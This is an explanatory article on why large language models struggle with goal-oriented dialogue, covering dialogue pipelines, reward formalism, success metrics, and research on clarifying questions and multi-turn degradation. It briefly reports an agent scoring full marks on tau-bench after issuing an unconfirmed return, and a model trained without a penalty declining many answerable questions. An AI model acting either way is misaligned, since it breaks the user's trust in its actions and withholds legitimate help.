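# Goal-oriented dialogue with large language models: why steering a model toward a set objective remains hard

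## What goal-oriented dialogue is and how its success is measured

Goal-oriented dialogue is conversation in which one party is responsible for bringing about a stated outcome, such as a booked flight, a refund or a sale. The conversation succeeds if that outcome is reached. Suppose a customer tells a travel assistant that she has a week free in June and wants to get away. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce fluent replies. It says June is a lovely month to travel, describes Lisbon and the Norwegian fjords, and wishes her a wonderful trip. She thanks it and leaves without a ticket. The conversation failed, even though the replies were pleasant and probably accurate, because the assistant didn't book anything or find out what she could spend or whether she likes walking.

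*Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) makes the same point with the example of a travel agent. A model instructed to play the agent produces realistic replies that a person may well rate as helpful, but it tends to guess at an itinerary. A good agent would first ask whether the customer is an active person, or suggest a beach and see how she reacts. A goal-oriented dialogue succeeds only if it achieves its goal, such as getting the customer the right ticket, however dull or charming the conversation is. Open-ended chat has no such test, because nothing outside the conversation depends on it.

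The operator is the person or business that sets the agent's objective, and the counterpart is the person the agent talks to. Someone who asks her own assistant to plan a holiday is both. When an airline deploys an agent to rebook stranded passengers, the airline is the operator and the passenger is the counterpart. Both want the passenger on another plane, so their goals mostly coincide, at least until she asks for something her fare does not allow. In sales, the goals can conflict, because the operator wants a purchase at a good price, while the counterpart may want a lower price or not want the product at all.

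### The four-part design

For decades engineers built such agents from separate components. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the pattern to GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977. GUS used a frame, essentially a form with slots for the facts the task requires: origin city, destination city, date and time. The system had to fill the slots with what the user intended and then perform the action. Phone assistants such as Apple's Siri brought the design into wide commercial use around 2010.

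In its mature form the work passes through four steps:

1. Language understanding turns a sentence into labelled values. From a request for morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday, it extracts the domain (air travel), the intent (show flights) and the value of each slot.
2. State tracking carries those values across turns. If a user asks for a cheap restaurant and then adds that it should be Thai and downtown, the tracker holds all three constraints together.
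3. The dialogue policy chooses the next move. The simplest policy asks questions until every slot is full, then searches the database and reports back. A more careful one checks how confident the system is in what it heard. At low confidence it asks the user to repeat, somewhat higher up it asks for explicit confirmation, and higher still it slips the confirmation into the next question ("When do you want to travel to Shanghai?").
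4. Language generation puts the chosen move into words, often by filling a template.

Developers often trained the understanding, tracking and generation components separately but trained the policy inside the assembled system, according to *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020).

This design gave the operator a good deal of control. Every slot and permitted action had a name, so a developer could see which value was wrong and write company rules directly into the policy. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a bank's agent that must collect a password before it may transfer funds. This rule removes the transfer from the available actions until the agent has the password, so the customer can't get around it by rewording the request.

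This control required developers to label intents and dialogue states by hand for each new domain, a drawback that *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) weighs against the design's interpretability. Many early policies were flow charts, with the system's questions as nodes and the user's possible answers as the paths between them. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) names their rigid structure and proneness to error as the main drawbacks. Speech recognition errors made these problems worse. Young and colleagues put word error rates at 15 to 30 percent in many real settings, such as cars and public spaces, and a system that treats every input as correct will soon follow the wrong branch of its flow chart. Their remedy was to replace the single tracked state with a belief state, a probability for each thing the user might want, which the system revises after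 every turn. A misheard word then does less harm, and repetition gradually raises the probability of what the user actually wants. But even a moderately sized system could have more than ten billion possible states, so the method depended on approximations.

A deeper limit was that designers had to foresee what people would talk about. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, collected bargaining conversations in which one buyer wanted a couple of movies thrown in with a DVD player and another mentioned a sick mother, neither of which fits a slot in a frame built for prices. They kept separate modules but made them less rigid. A parser reduced each utterance to a rough move such as "propose, price 150", a manager chose the answering move, and a generator that had access to the whole conversation wrote the reply. They avoided using one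 neural network for everything because the networks of the time were hard to steer when they learned strategy and wording together, and a typical bot simply agreed to the other side's price. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and reward, often made such networks produce ungrammatical or repetitive text.

Large language models made separate modules much less necessary. In *InstructTODS*, Chung, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023) had a single off-the-shelf model summarise what the user wanted in plain language, turn the summary into a database query, and write the reply from the results. It used no list of slots and no labelled conversations. They tested it on MultiWOZ, a standard collection of written conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants. Human evaluators found its replies more helpful, informative and human than those of the best existing system. Its task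 success rate was 76.2 percent, level with the weakest of five systems trained on labelled conversations and about ten points below the strongest. Those models are long out of date, but the results show that a system can give better replies without completing more tasks.

When a single model replaces the pipeline, designers put the goal and the permitted actions in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. *METRO* (2026), a paper on learning negotiation strategies from expert transcripts, includes a prompt that assigns the model the role of buyer, gives it a target price, and lists eleven moves from "greet" to "disagree with proposal". Before each line, the model must assess progress, set a goal for the next turn, and pick a move. The list replaces the set of moves built into the old policy module. That module could not produce a move its designers had left out, but a language model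 can ignore the list and write something else.

### Conversation as a sequence of decisions

Hong and colleagues describe dialogue as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made over time. The state s_t is the conversation so far. The action a_t is what the agent produces next, either a whole utterance or a single token (a word or part of one). When the agent finishes speaking, the counterpart replies, and the next state adds the agent's words and the reply to the conversation. At the last step, T, the agent receives a reward r(s_T), for instance 1 if the customer has a suitable booking and 0 if not.

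This is harder than a board game because the counterpart has hidden traits, written z, such as a budget, tastes, and a degree of patience. These traits influence how she replies and which outcome would be good for her. The agent never observes z and has only the conversation as evidence. The older systems explicitly calculated a belief state over such unknowns. Hong and colleagues point out that a language model doesn't need to do this, since it can infer the traits implicitly from the conversation history.

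Three definitions complete the picture. A policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent acts: the probability that it takes action a in state s. The discounted return is the sum of rewards from the present step onward, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect on average if it follows its policy from there:

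V^π(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]

Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π. If the only reward comes at the end, the return at step t is γ^(T−t)·r(s_T), the final reward discounted once for each remaining step.

Suppose half of all customers want a beach holiday and half want a mountain holiday, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. An agent that books a beach holiday at once succeeds half the time, so that action has an expected value of 0.5. An agent that asks first and books correctly one turn later gets 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Asking therefore has nearly twice the value of guessing, even though it doesn't complete a booking.

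The choice of unit can change which strategy scores higher. If every token counts as a step, a forty-token question reduces the value of the same success to 0.95^40, or about 0.13, and guessing scores higher. A designer who counts in tokens therefore needs a discount factor very close to 1.

The operator chooses the reward, and different rewards produce different agents for the same task. Young and colleagues report a common scheme from tourist-information systems that gives 20 points for a successful dialogue and subtracts one for each turn. An eight-turn dialogue therefore scores 12 if it succeeds and −8 if it fails, so the scheme rewards brevity as well as success. For a bargaining task, He and colleagues trained agents on three separate rewards, one for the agent's own profit, one for equal outcomes on both sides and one for prolonging the conversation as much as possible.

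### Five measures of the outcome

Young and colleagues warn against relying on users to say whether a conversation worked. Many will answer yes to be polite, and others will answer no because they expected something the system could never do. Researchers have therefore looked for outcomes they can check without relying on anyone's opinion, with mixed success.

In customer service, success can be measured by checking the final state of the company's database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives a score of 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should and the customer has received the necessary information, and 0 otherwise. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 even after breaking a rule, for instance by issuing a return the customer never confirmed.

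**Donation.** In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) randomly paired paid online workers and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to donate part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. The persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity. After at least ten turns, both people privately entered the amount they wanted to give. Across the dataset's 1,017 conversations, 54 percent of the persuadees donated.

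The private entry was essential. In the 300 conversations that the researchers annotated in detail, 236 persuadees agreed to donate, but 88 of them then gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. Treating agreement in the conversation as success would have been wrong for well over a third of those who agreed.

Even a reliably measured outcome does not show what caused it. Wang and colleagues labelled ten persuasion strategies and found that only giving practical information about how to donate was associated with a significantly higher chance of a donation overall. They add that people who already meant to give may have asked how.

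Recent work mostly replaces the persuadee with a second language model. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the average donation out of a $2 payment. Its simulated persuadees gave something in 85 to 97 percent of conversations, depending on the model and the set-up. The gap between that range and 54 percent doesn't measure the models' persuasive skill, because both the persuader and the persuadee had changed.

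**Price margin.** CraigslistBargain, the task that He and colleagues introduced, consists of 6,682 conversations in which paid workers haggle over real listings from the classified-advertisement site Craigslist. Both sides see the listing price. The buyer also receives a private target, set at 50, 70 or 90 percent of it, and either side may walk away. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, t_b is the buyer's target, t_s the seller's, m the midpoint between them and p the agreed price. The buyer's margin is

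(m − p) / (m − t_b)

The buyer's margin is 1 if the buyer gets their target price, 0 at the midpoint between the two sides' targets, and −1 at the seller's target. In one recorded conversation, a television was listed at $275 and the buyer's target was $192, so the midpoint was $233.50. The two settled on $225, which gives the buyer a margin of (233.50 − 225) / (233.50 − 192) = 8.50 / 41.50, or about 0.20. The seller's margin is −0.20, because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The buyer also got free delivery, which the margin does not include.

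Two details affect how to interpret the margin. First, a one-dollar change in price moves it more when the buyer's and seller's targets are closer together. On a $100 item, one dollar changes the margin by 0.04 if the buyer's target is $50 and by 0.20 if it is $90. Second, researchers score failed negotiations differently. He and colleagues assign −1, which makes walking away as bad for the buyer as paying the full listing price. Chen and colleagues assign 0, which makes walking away as good for the buyer as a deal at the midpoint between the targets, and better than any deal at a higher price. An agent trained under one convention could therefore score poorly under the other.

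The share of conversations that end in a deal is a worse measure of negotiating skill than the margin. In Chen and colleagues' trials without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-v4-Flash reached agreement with a simulated seller 97 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for Qwen3.8-Flash. But DeepSeek's average margin was 0.16, while Qwen's was 0.40.

**Judged social goal.** Many goals, such as persuading a friend to come on a weekend trip, don't produce a price or record that can be scored. Sotopia, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, places two characters in a social scene and gives each a profile and a private goal. A judge, usually another language model, reads the conversation and scores how far each character achieved the goal. It also scores six other dimensions: believability, the relationship, knowledge gained, secrets kept, social rules, and financial or material benefit.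 An agent that achieves its goal by insulting the other character can therefore score well on the goal but poorly on other dimensions.

Such a judge can give partial credit, which is useful but open to dispute. In one scene that Chen and colleagues examined, the agent wanted to buy a tile for about $14. Episodes in which it opened low and then settled at between $14.50 and $16 earned goal scores averaging slightly over 8 out of 10. In two others, it opened low and then withdrew, and these earned 3. The judge has to decide without a formula whether a missed purchase deserves 3 points or none.

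**Purchase.** Jurafsky and Martin list buying a product among the standard tasks of dialogue systems. For a seller, the natural measure of success is whether the counterpart pays, and sales benchmarks and trials with real customers are meant to test this. Payment is harder to fake than polite agreement. It is also the measure on which the operator's and counterpart's goals can diverge most, because a sale counts as a success for the operator even if the customer did not need the product.

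## Why training for good replies does not produce pursuit of a goal

Developers usually make a conversational agent by training a language model first to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and finally to write replies that people or other models prefer. In their standard form, none of these stages scores the model on how the conversation ends, so the travel assistant that praised Lisbon but didn't book anything could have done well at all three.

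### What each stage rewards

During pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the loss

−log p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. A transcript of a sales call counts the same whether the seller closed the deal or lost it. Suppose one in five sellers in the training text asks about the customer's budget before recommending a product. The loss is then lowest if the model, in the same situation, also asks about one time in five. It reproduces mediocre salespeople in proportion to their numbers. Hong and colleagues make a similar distinction: a language model can imagine what a human could do in a conversation, which differs from what an optimal agent should do. A prompt that asks for an excellent seller helps only as far as the text contained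 such sellers and made them recognisable.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller set of conversations that developers consider good examples. The model learns to imitate better replies, but the loss still measures resemblance to the examples, which may contain few questions. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, searched UltraChat, a synthetic collection of conversations for this stage, and found that the assistant asked a question in only 11.83 percent of the samples.

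The third stage is preference training. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. A reward model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the predicted score. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model to make preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. Both normally use single-turn optimization, which scores each reply without regard to how it affects the rest of the conversation.

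Training for good replies discourages clarifying questions, because their benefit appears only after the user has answered. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators therefore prefer a complete answer based on an assumption to a question that doesn't yet give an answer.

### One reply or the whole conversation

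Let s again stand for the conversation so far, a for the agent's reply and π for its policy. Let r̂(s, a) be the score that raters, or a model of them, give to the reply. The two objectives are then:

Single-turn: J₁(π) = E[r̂(s, a)]

Multi-turn: J(π) = E[r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …]

In the single-turn objective, s comes from a fixed collection of conversations, and training treats the conversation as over once the model has replied. In the multi-turn objective, the reply influences what the counterpart says next, and the agent has to continue from there. Hong and colleagues call the single-turn version a bandit objective, after the slot-machine problem in which each pull pays out separately. If the best reply depends on something the user has not revealed, a model trained on the single-turn objective gives its best guess instead of trying to find out.

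Consider a customer who wants a beach, city or mountain holiday, each with probability 1/3, and who tells the agent only that she wants a week away in June. The agent can book something at once, which succeeds with probability 1/3. Or it can ask what kind of holiday she likes, after which it succeeds with probability 0.9, one turn later. With a discount factor of 0.95, asking is worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Now suppose that raters who see only the first reply give the confident itinerary 0.5 and the bare question 0.3. (All the numbers are invented for illustration.)

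| First reply | Raters' score for that reply | Expected return from the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Ask | 0.3 | 0.86 |

Single-turn optimization trains the model to guess, while multi-turn optimization trains it to ask the question. In the single-turn case, more raters would only estimate the same 0.5 and 0.3 more precisely, and a stronger optimizer would make the model guess more consistently.

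The objectives of giving good replies and pursuing a goal would agree if raters scored each reply by its Q-value, the average return from giving that reply and then continuing well. A model could then learn from one reply at a time and still learn to ask questions. But raters' scores leave out how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, and raters can't easily account for this without seeing or predicting what comes next.

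The multi-turn objective doesn't always favour questions, either. If more than 85.5 percent of customers wanted a beach holiday, booking one immediately would have a higher expected return than asking first.

### What preference training does to questions

Shaikh and colleagues tested whether real training has this effect. They studied grounding, which is how people in a conversation make sure they understand each other, and looked for three signs of it: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see". They took 100 human conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and the Save the Children donation task. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the messages.

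On average, the model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the human ones to contain one of these acts. The gap in follow-up questions varied considerably with the task. Human persuaders asked them in 8.2 percent of their messages and the model in 1.7 percent. In emotional support, the figures were 27.9 percent for humans and 10.8 percent for the model. In teaching, both asked them at about the same rate, around 12 percent.

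To find out how training affects a model's use of follow-ups, clarifications and acknowledgments, researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on UltraChat and then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset. They saved ten versions during each stage and measured how well each version's use of the three acts matched the places where people used them. The amount of fine-tuning made no detectable difference. More DPO was associated with worse agreement on all three acts, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgments. A likely reason is that 18.35 percent of the rejected replies in UltraFeedback contained a question, compared with 13.77 percent of the preferred ones.

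"Agreement" here refers to timing, and the raw frequencies changed less consistently. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-ups fell from 20.0 percent of messages with the fine-tuned Mistral to 16.0 percent with the DPO version, but acknowledgments rose from 12.1 to 19.1 percent. Clarifications stayed below 1 percent in both. The ten versions also came from a single training run, so they are not independent experiments. But the result was similar in a separate set of Llama 7B models, which other researchers had trained on preferences from real people. After DPO, these models used the three acts 12.1 percent less often on average, and their agreement with human timing fell by 42.5 percent.

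If the problem is that scores leave out the rest of the conversation, including it should help, and Zhang and colleagues tried this. They used factual questions with more than one possible meaning, such as a question about "football" that could refer to either of two sports. For each question, they simulated several users who each wanted a different answer. When the model asked a clarifying question, each user replied and the model then gave that user an answer. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. This estimates the Q-value by looking one exchange ahead.

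They compared DPO on these scores with DPO on scores from a standard reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The results below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the model's answers match the set of correct ones.

| Base model | Before preference training | Single-turn scores | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
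| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead improved on the starting model by five to seven points, while the single-turn scores changed the result by between minus 0.6 and plus 2.4 points. All the models in this comparison always asked one question, and the candidates in their preference data were all questions. The experiment therefore shows that single-turn scores are bad at picking the useful question from several plausible ones, but it doesn't test whether they favour answers over questions in general.

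Learning when to ask was harder. Zhang and colleagues also trained a Llama 2 model that could either answer or ask, again with simulated outcomes. It asked in 56 percent of cases and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often but at random.

Logs from real use show a similar imbalance in who asks questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed conversations with OpenAI models from the public WildChat collection and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users sought or offered clarification in 6 percent of their turns, and the models did so in 2 percent of theirs. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. In 45 percent of their turns, the models supplied more than the user had asked for.

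In MultiWOZ, where people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2 percent of their turns, so the models' 2 percent rate is not as bad as it looks. But the gap in follow-ups was much smaller, with users asking 1.7 times as many as the human assistants, and the assistants gave more than the user wanted in just 5 percent of turns. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but the figures suggest that the models fell short mainly in drawing the user out, and less in resolving ambiguous wording.

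### Newer training on long episodes

Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments, and training has also changed. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, describes an extension of post-training (all training after pretraining) from single responses to tasks in which a model interacts with tools, environments and users over many turns.

Some of this training comes close to goal-oriented dialogue. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, trained a 560-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in more than 10,000 simulated environments from over 20 domains. Each automatically generated task has a description, a user profile and rubrics for judging the result. The model scored 88.2 percent on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)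 reports that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super in 21 kinds of environment, including multi-turn dialogue. Training by imitation can now use longer exchanges too. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes generated conversations in which a simulated user keeps refining a request. A model trained on this data scored 60 on τ²-bench without reinforcement learning devoted to that skill.

Developers now train leading models on more than single turns, but they still use the older methods too. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small NVIDIA model for fast conversation, trained with both RLHF and environments for conversational tool use. In *NeoHorse-1* (2026), the fine-tuning data consists of long records of tool use, but each training example is one user request and the agent's work on it, with the earlier conversation as context. The model learns to continue a long conversation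 without any signal about how its reply affects the next request.

For tasks that no program can easily check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the usual reward model with a language model that judges trajectories, the complete records of what the policy produced, against written criteria. A trajectory can be a whole conversation or a single answer with the reasoning before it, so this change doesn't show whether the training rewards anything beyond the next reply.

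Whether newer models ask enough clarifying questions is a separate matter from how developers trained them. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, tested 16 model configurations on ambiguous requests, with a simulated user who could answer up to five questions. Fourteen asked about one to two questions per request. Most configurations therefore did ask, but in ordinary use not every request is ambiguous. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), a paper on clarifying subjective preferences, still calls clarifying behaviour scarce in practice.

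K2-V2, one of the two exceptions, shows that multi-turn data alone doesn't guarantee that a model will ask questions. It asked about one question in every 500 conversations and identified the user's meaning only 39 percent of the time. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the developers had fine-tuned the model on simulated multi-turn conversations, including exchanges with tools and mathematics lessons in which the user played the teacher and the model played the student. A model can learn to sustain a long exchange from such data without learning to find out what a customer wants.

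The simulated users in training also matter. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that developers train tool-using agents almost exclusively with simulated users who state every detail clearly. To test the effect of missing information, they gave each sentence in the simulated user's replies a 0.4 probability of being replaced by a marker meaning "inaudible". A small Qwen model trained with fully informative users completed 53.9 percent of τ²-bench retail tasks with complete replies and 41.2 percent with the damaged ones.

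Telling the agent to ask for missing details had little effect on its success. In a second set of booking tasks, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap, but success rose by only 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 for the trained one. Reinforcement learning on whole conversations had added 16.8 points. The agent often couldn't tell which details it lacked, and listed as missing about half of those it had already received. Standard reinforcement learning with incomplete replies gave no reliable improvement either, so exposing an agent to such replies is not enough to teach it to deal with them.

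Developers also avoid scoring questions by their results because doing so takes a lot of computation. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains a model to clarify software tasks, rejects final task success as the reward. Each training step would require complete runs by a coding agent, with up to 30 actions for every set of questions, and the result would not show which question had helped. The method instead scores questions for relevance, variety, lack of redundancy and whether the user could answer them. This takes less computation, but it again judges a question mostly by how it looks when the model asks it.

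### The case for answering first

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that an early guess is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasion, rather than simply an error. They add that users generally expect an immediate provisional answer and don't want repeated questions. They argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention.

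This partly agrees with the single-turn explanation, since single-turn training rewards guessing. The claim about missing information is correct for a model that must answer from the conversation as it stands. But an agent can change the conversation by asking a question, and training can influence whether it asks. The argument is stronger when it concerns users, because a provisional answer can serve the same purpose as a question.

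Suppose the travel agent proposes a beach holiday without booking it, and the proposal is right a third of the time. When it is wrong, the customer says what she wants, and the agent succeeds one turn later with probability 0.9, as it would have after asking. The expected return is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.855, or about 0.90, compared with 0.86 from asking first. This advantage depends on customers correcting the agent. If more than about 8 percent of those who receive a wrong proposal leave or accept it without comment, asking first is better. The guess must also be reversible, such as a draft itinerary rather than a non-refundable ticket.

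Users often correct models. In the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues examined in 2025, 18 percent of user turns corrected a misunderstanding, compared with 3 percent when a person played the assistant. In 10.7 percent of WildChat sessions, users restarted a request from the previous half hour. Corrections also tended to cluster. The probability that a turn signalled a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 if the previous turn had signalled one. Difficult requests may explain some of this clustering, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that one correction usually fixes the problem.

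Asking too many questions is also a problem, and Ta and colleagues penalize it in their score. A conversation earns 1 point if the model identifies the user's meaning, and loses points for the length of the model's messages and for unhelpful questions. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both succeeded in about 79 percent of conversations, but GPT-4.1 asked 1.2 questions on average and scored 0.66, while Llama 4 Scout asked 2.1 and scored 0.44. K2-Think V2 succeeded 74 percent of the time but asked more than four questions and lost so many points for length that it scored −4.2. The ranking depends on how many points the researchers chose to deduct per word, and they note that extra confirmation may be worth more when the stakes are high.

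Rewarding caution without penalizing excessive caution can produce the opposite fault. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), researchers trained a model to decline questions it could not answer and to say what was missing. When they removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined far more of them and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) describes a reward that addresses both faults. It gives credit for helpful questions only if the final answer is correct, and it takes into account how many turns the model used to reach that answer.

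## When the user reveals the goal piece by piece

Users often supply missing details as a conversation goes on, so even an agent that asks few questions may eventually get the information it needs. A traveller who wants a week away in June may mention two messages later that she can't stand heat, and later still that her brother is coming too. Her opening message is an underspecified request, which means it leaves out information needed to fulfil it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested models on conversations in which users supplied all the missing information one piece at a time. The models did much worse than when they received the same information at once.

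### One instruction, delivered in three ways

Laban and Hayashi took instructions from existing tests and cut each into "shards", small pieces that together contain the same information. One of them is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. The answer is five hours, because he gains 20 an hour and loses 8. The opening shard always states the general aim, and each of the others adds a detail:

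1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It has the full list of shards, and after the opening it rewords and sends at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fits the conversation. The tested model can ask, answer or comment, and its instructions don't mention that more details are coming. A classifier labels each reply, and if the reply attempts an answer, a program extracts and scores it. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the shards run out. These rules are lenient because a wrong early answer is not penalized in itself.

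For comparison, the same models received the original instruction in a single message and, in a separate test, all the shards at once as a bulleted list. With the list, models kept on average 95.1 percent of their score with the original instruction, so the rewording alone lowered scores only slightly.

The main experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions across six tasks. With ten runs per instruction in each condition, it produced more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces. GPT-4.1's losses were close to the average:

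| Task | Full instruction | All shards at once | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The paper gives the size of the drop as 39 percent, 25 points and 35 percent in different places. The 39 percent is a relative loss averaged over models and tasks, and it matches the full table of results. The 25 points are an absolute difference, from 90 to 65 percent, or a relative loss of 28 percent. No model averages 90 percent over all six tasks, because captions and summaries score low even with complete instructions, so the 25-point figure presumably covers only some of the tasks or models. The 35 percent appears in the caption of an overview diagram,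 which doesn't define it.

An average can fall in two ways. Suppose a model used to score 90 in every run. It might now score 60 every time, or it might score 90 in half its runs and 30 in the rest. Laban and Hayashi separate these cases with two measures, where S is the set of scores from the ten runs of one instruction:

Aptitude: A = 90th percentile of S

Unreliability: U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

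When models received the instruction piece by piece instead of all at once, aptitude fell by 16 percent on average and unreliability rose by 112 percent. A model's good and bad runs on the same piecemeal instruction were about 50 points apart. The paper concludes that models mostly lose reliability, not ability. But aptitude is a lenient measure on tasks with right or wrong answers, because two correct runs out of ten are enough for a score of 100. The small drop in aptitude therefore shows only that the models could still solve most problems occasionally. A customer usually has only one conversation and may get a bad run.

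In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and Hayashi divided 31 instructions into two to eight shards instead of five or more, and two were enough to cause the problem. Unreliability stayed at around 30 points even with the models' temperature (the amount of randomness in their word choice) set to zero. But the drop disappeared for translation, where each turn supplied two more sentences of a document and the model could finish each part before moving on. In the snowball problem, the last shard changes the whole answer, much as the news that her brother is coming changes the traveller's booking.

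### How the conversations go wrong

Laban and Hayashi trace the failures to four behaviors that tend to reinforce one another. Models answer before they have the necessary facts, so they make assumptions about whatever is missing. They later rely too heavily on their earlier wrong attempts, patching them when they should start again. They also write too much, which leaves more room for assumptions that they may then confuse with the user's requirements.

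The snowball problem shows how this can happen. After four shards, a model may calculate that 60 snowballs at 20 an hour take three hours, assuming without saying so that none melt. When the user then mentions melting, a model that patches its old answer might work out that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and add 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is still wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time. A model that started again from the five facts would probably get it right.

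The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others, even though they reasoned before each reply. Their replies were also 33 percent longer on average. Models gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to the turns in between.

If models lose track of what the user said, repeating it should help. Laban and Hayashi tested this on four of the tasks, either by restating every shard in one extra message at the end or by repeating all the earlier shards at every turn.

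| Model | Full instruction | One shard per turn | Restated at the end | Restated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Restating at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, compared with less than a fifth for restating at every turn. But restating at the end is hard in practice because a system can't always tell which message will be the last. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation.

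Starting a new conversation also removes the model's earlier answers, which restating leaves in place. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much those answers matter. They took finished conversations from the same six tasks, kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The average score over all tasks rose only from 0.550 to 0.577.

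Results varied widely around this small average. Scores rose by 0.22 on software commands and fell by 0.13 on Python code, perhaps because an early draft of a program is often worth building on. Li and colleagues also replaced single replies in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and in 64 percent of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of the improvement may come from giving the model another try, but in a check on 40 conversations with one model, replacing a reply still scored 0.08 higher on average than an unedited retry. The model's own replies can therefore cause failures, but deleting all of them doesn't reliably prevent them. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost no help in predicting whether it did harm.

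### The case that models misread the user

Liu and colleagues, who defend early guessing as a rational response to training, propose a different explanation. They argue that models remain able to do the task but misjudge which task the user has in mind. They write C for the conversation so far, I for the user's intent and R for the response, and split the probability of a response into two factors:

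P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) · P(I | C)

P(R | I) is execution, the chance of producing the response once the intent is clear. P(I | C) is inference, the chance of recovering that intent from the conversation. The formula assumes that the rest of the conversation no longer matters once the model has identified the intent. In tests on four of the six tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 percent with complete instructions and 48.5 percent when the instructions came in pieces. If its execution stayed the same and it never got the right answer after misreading the task, it identified the intended task about 52 percent of the time.

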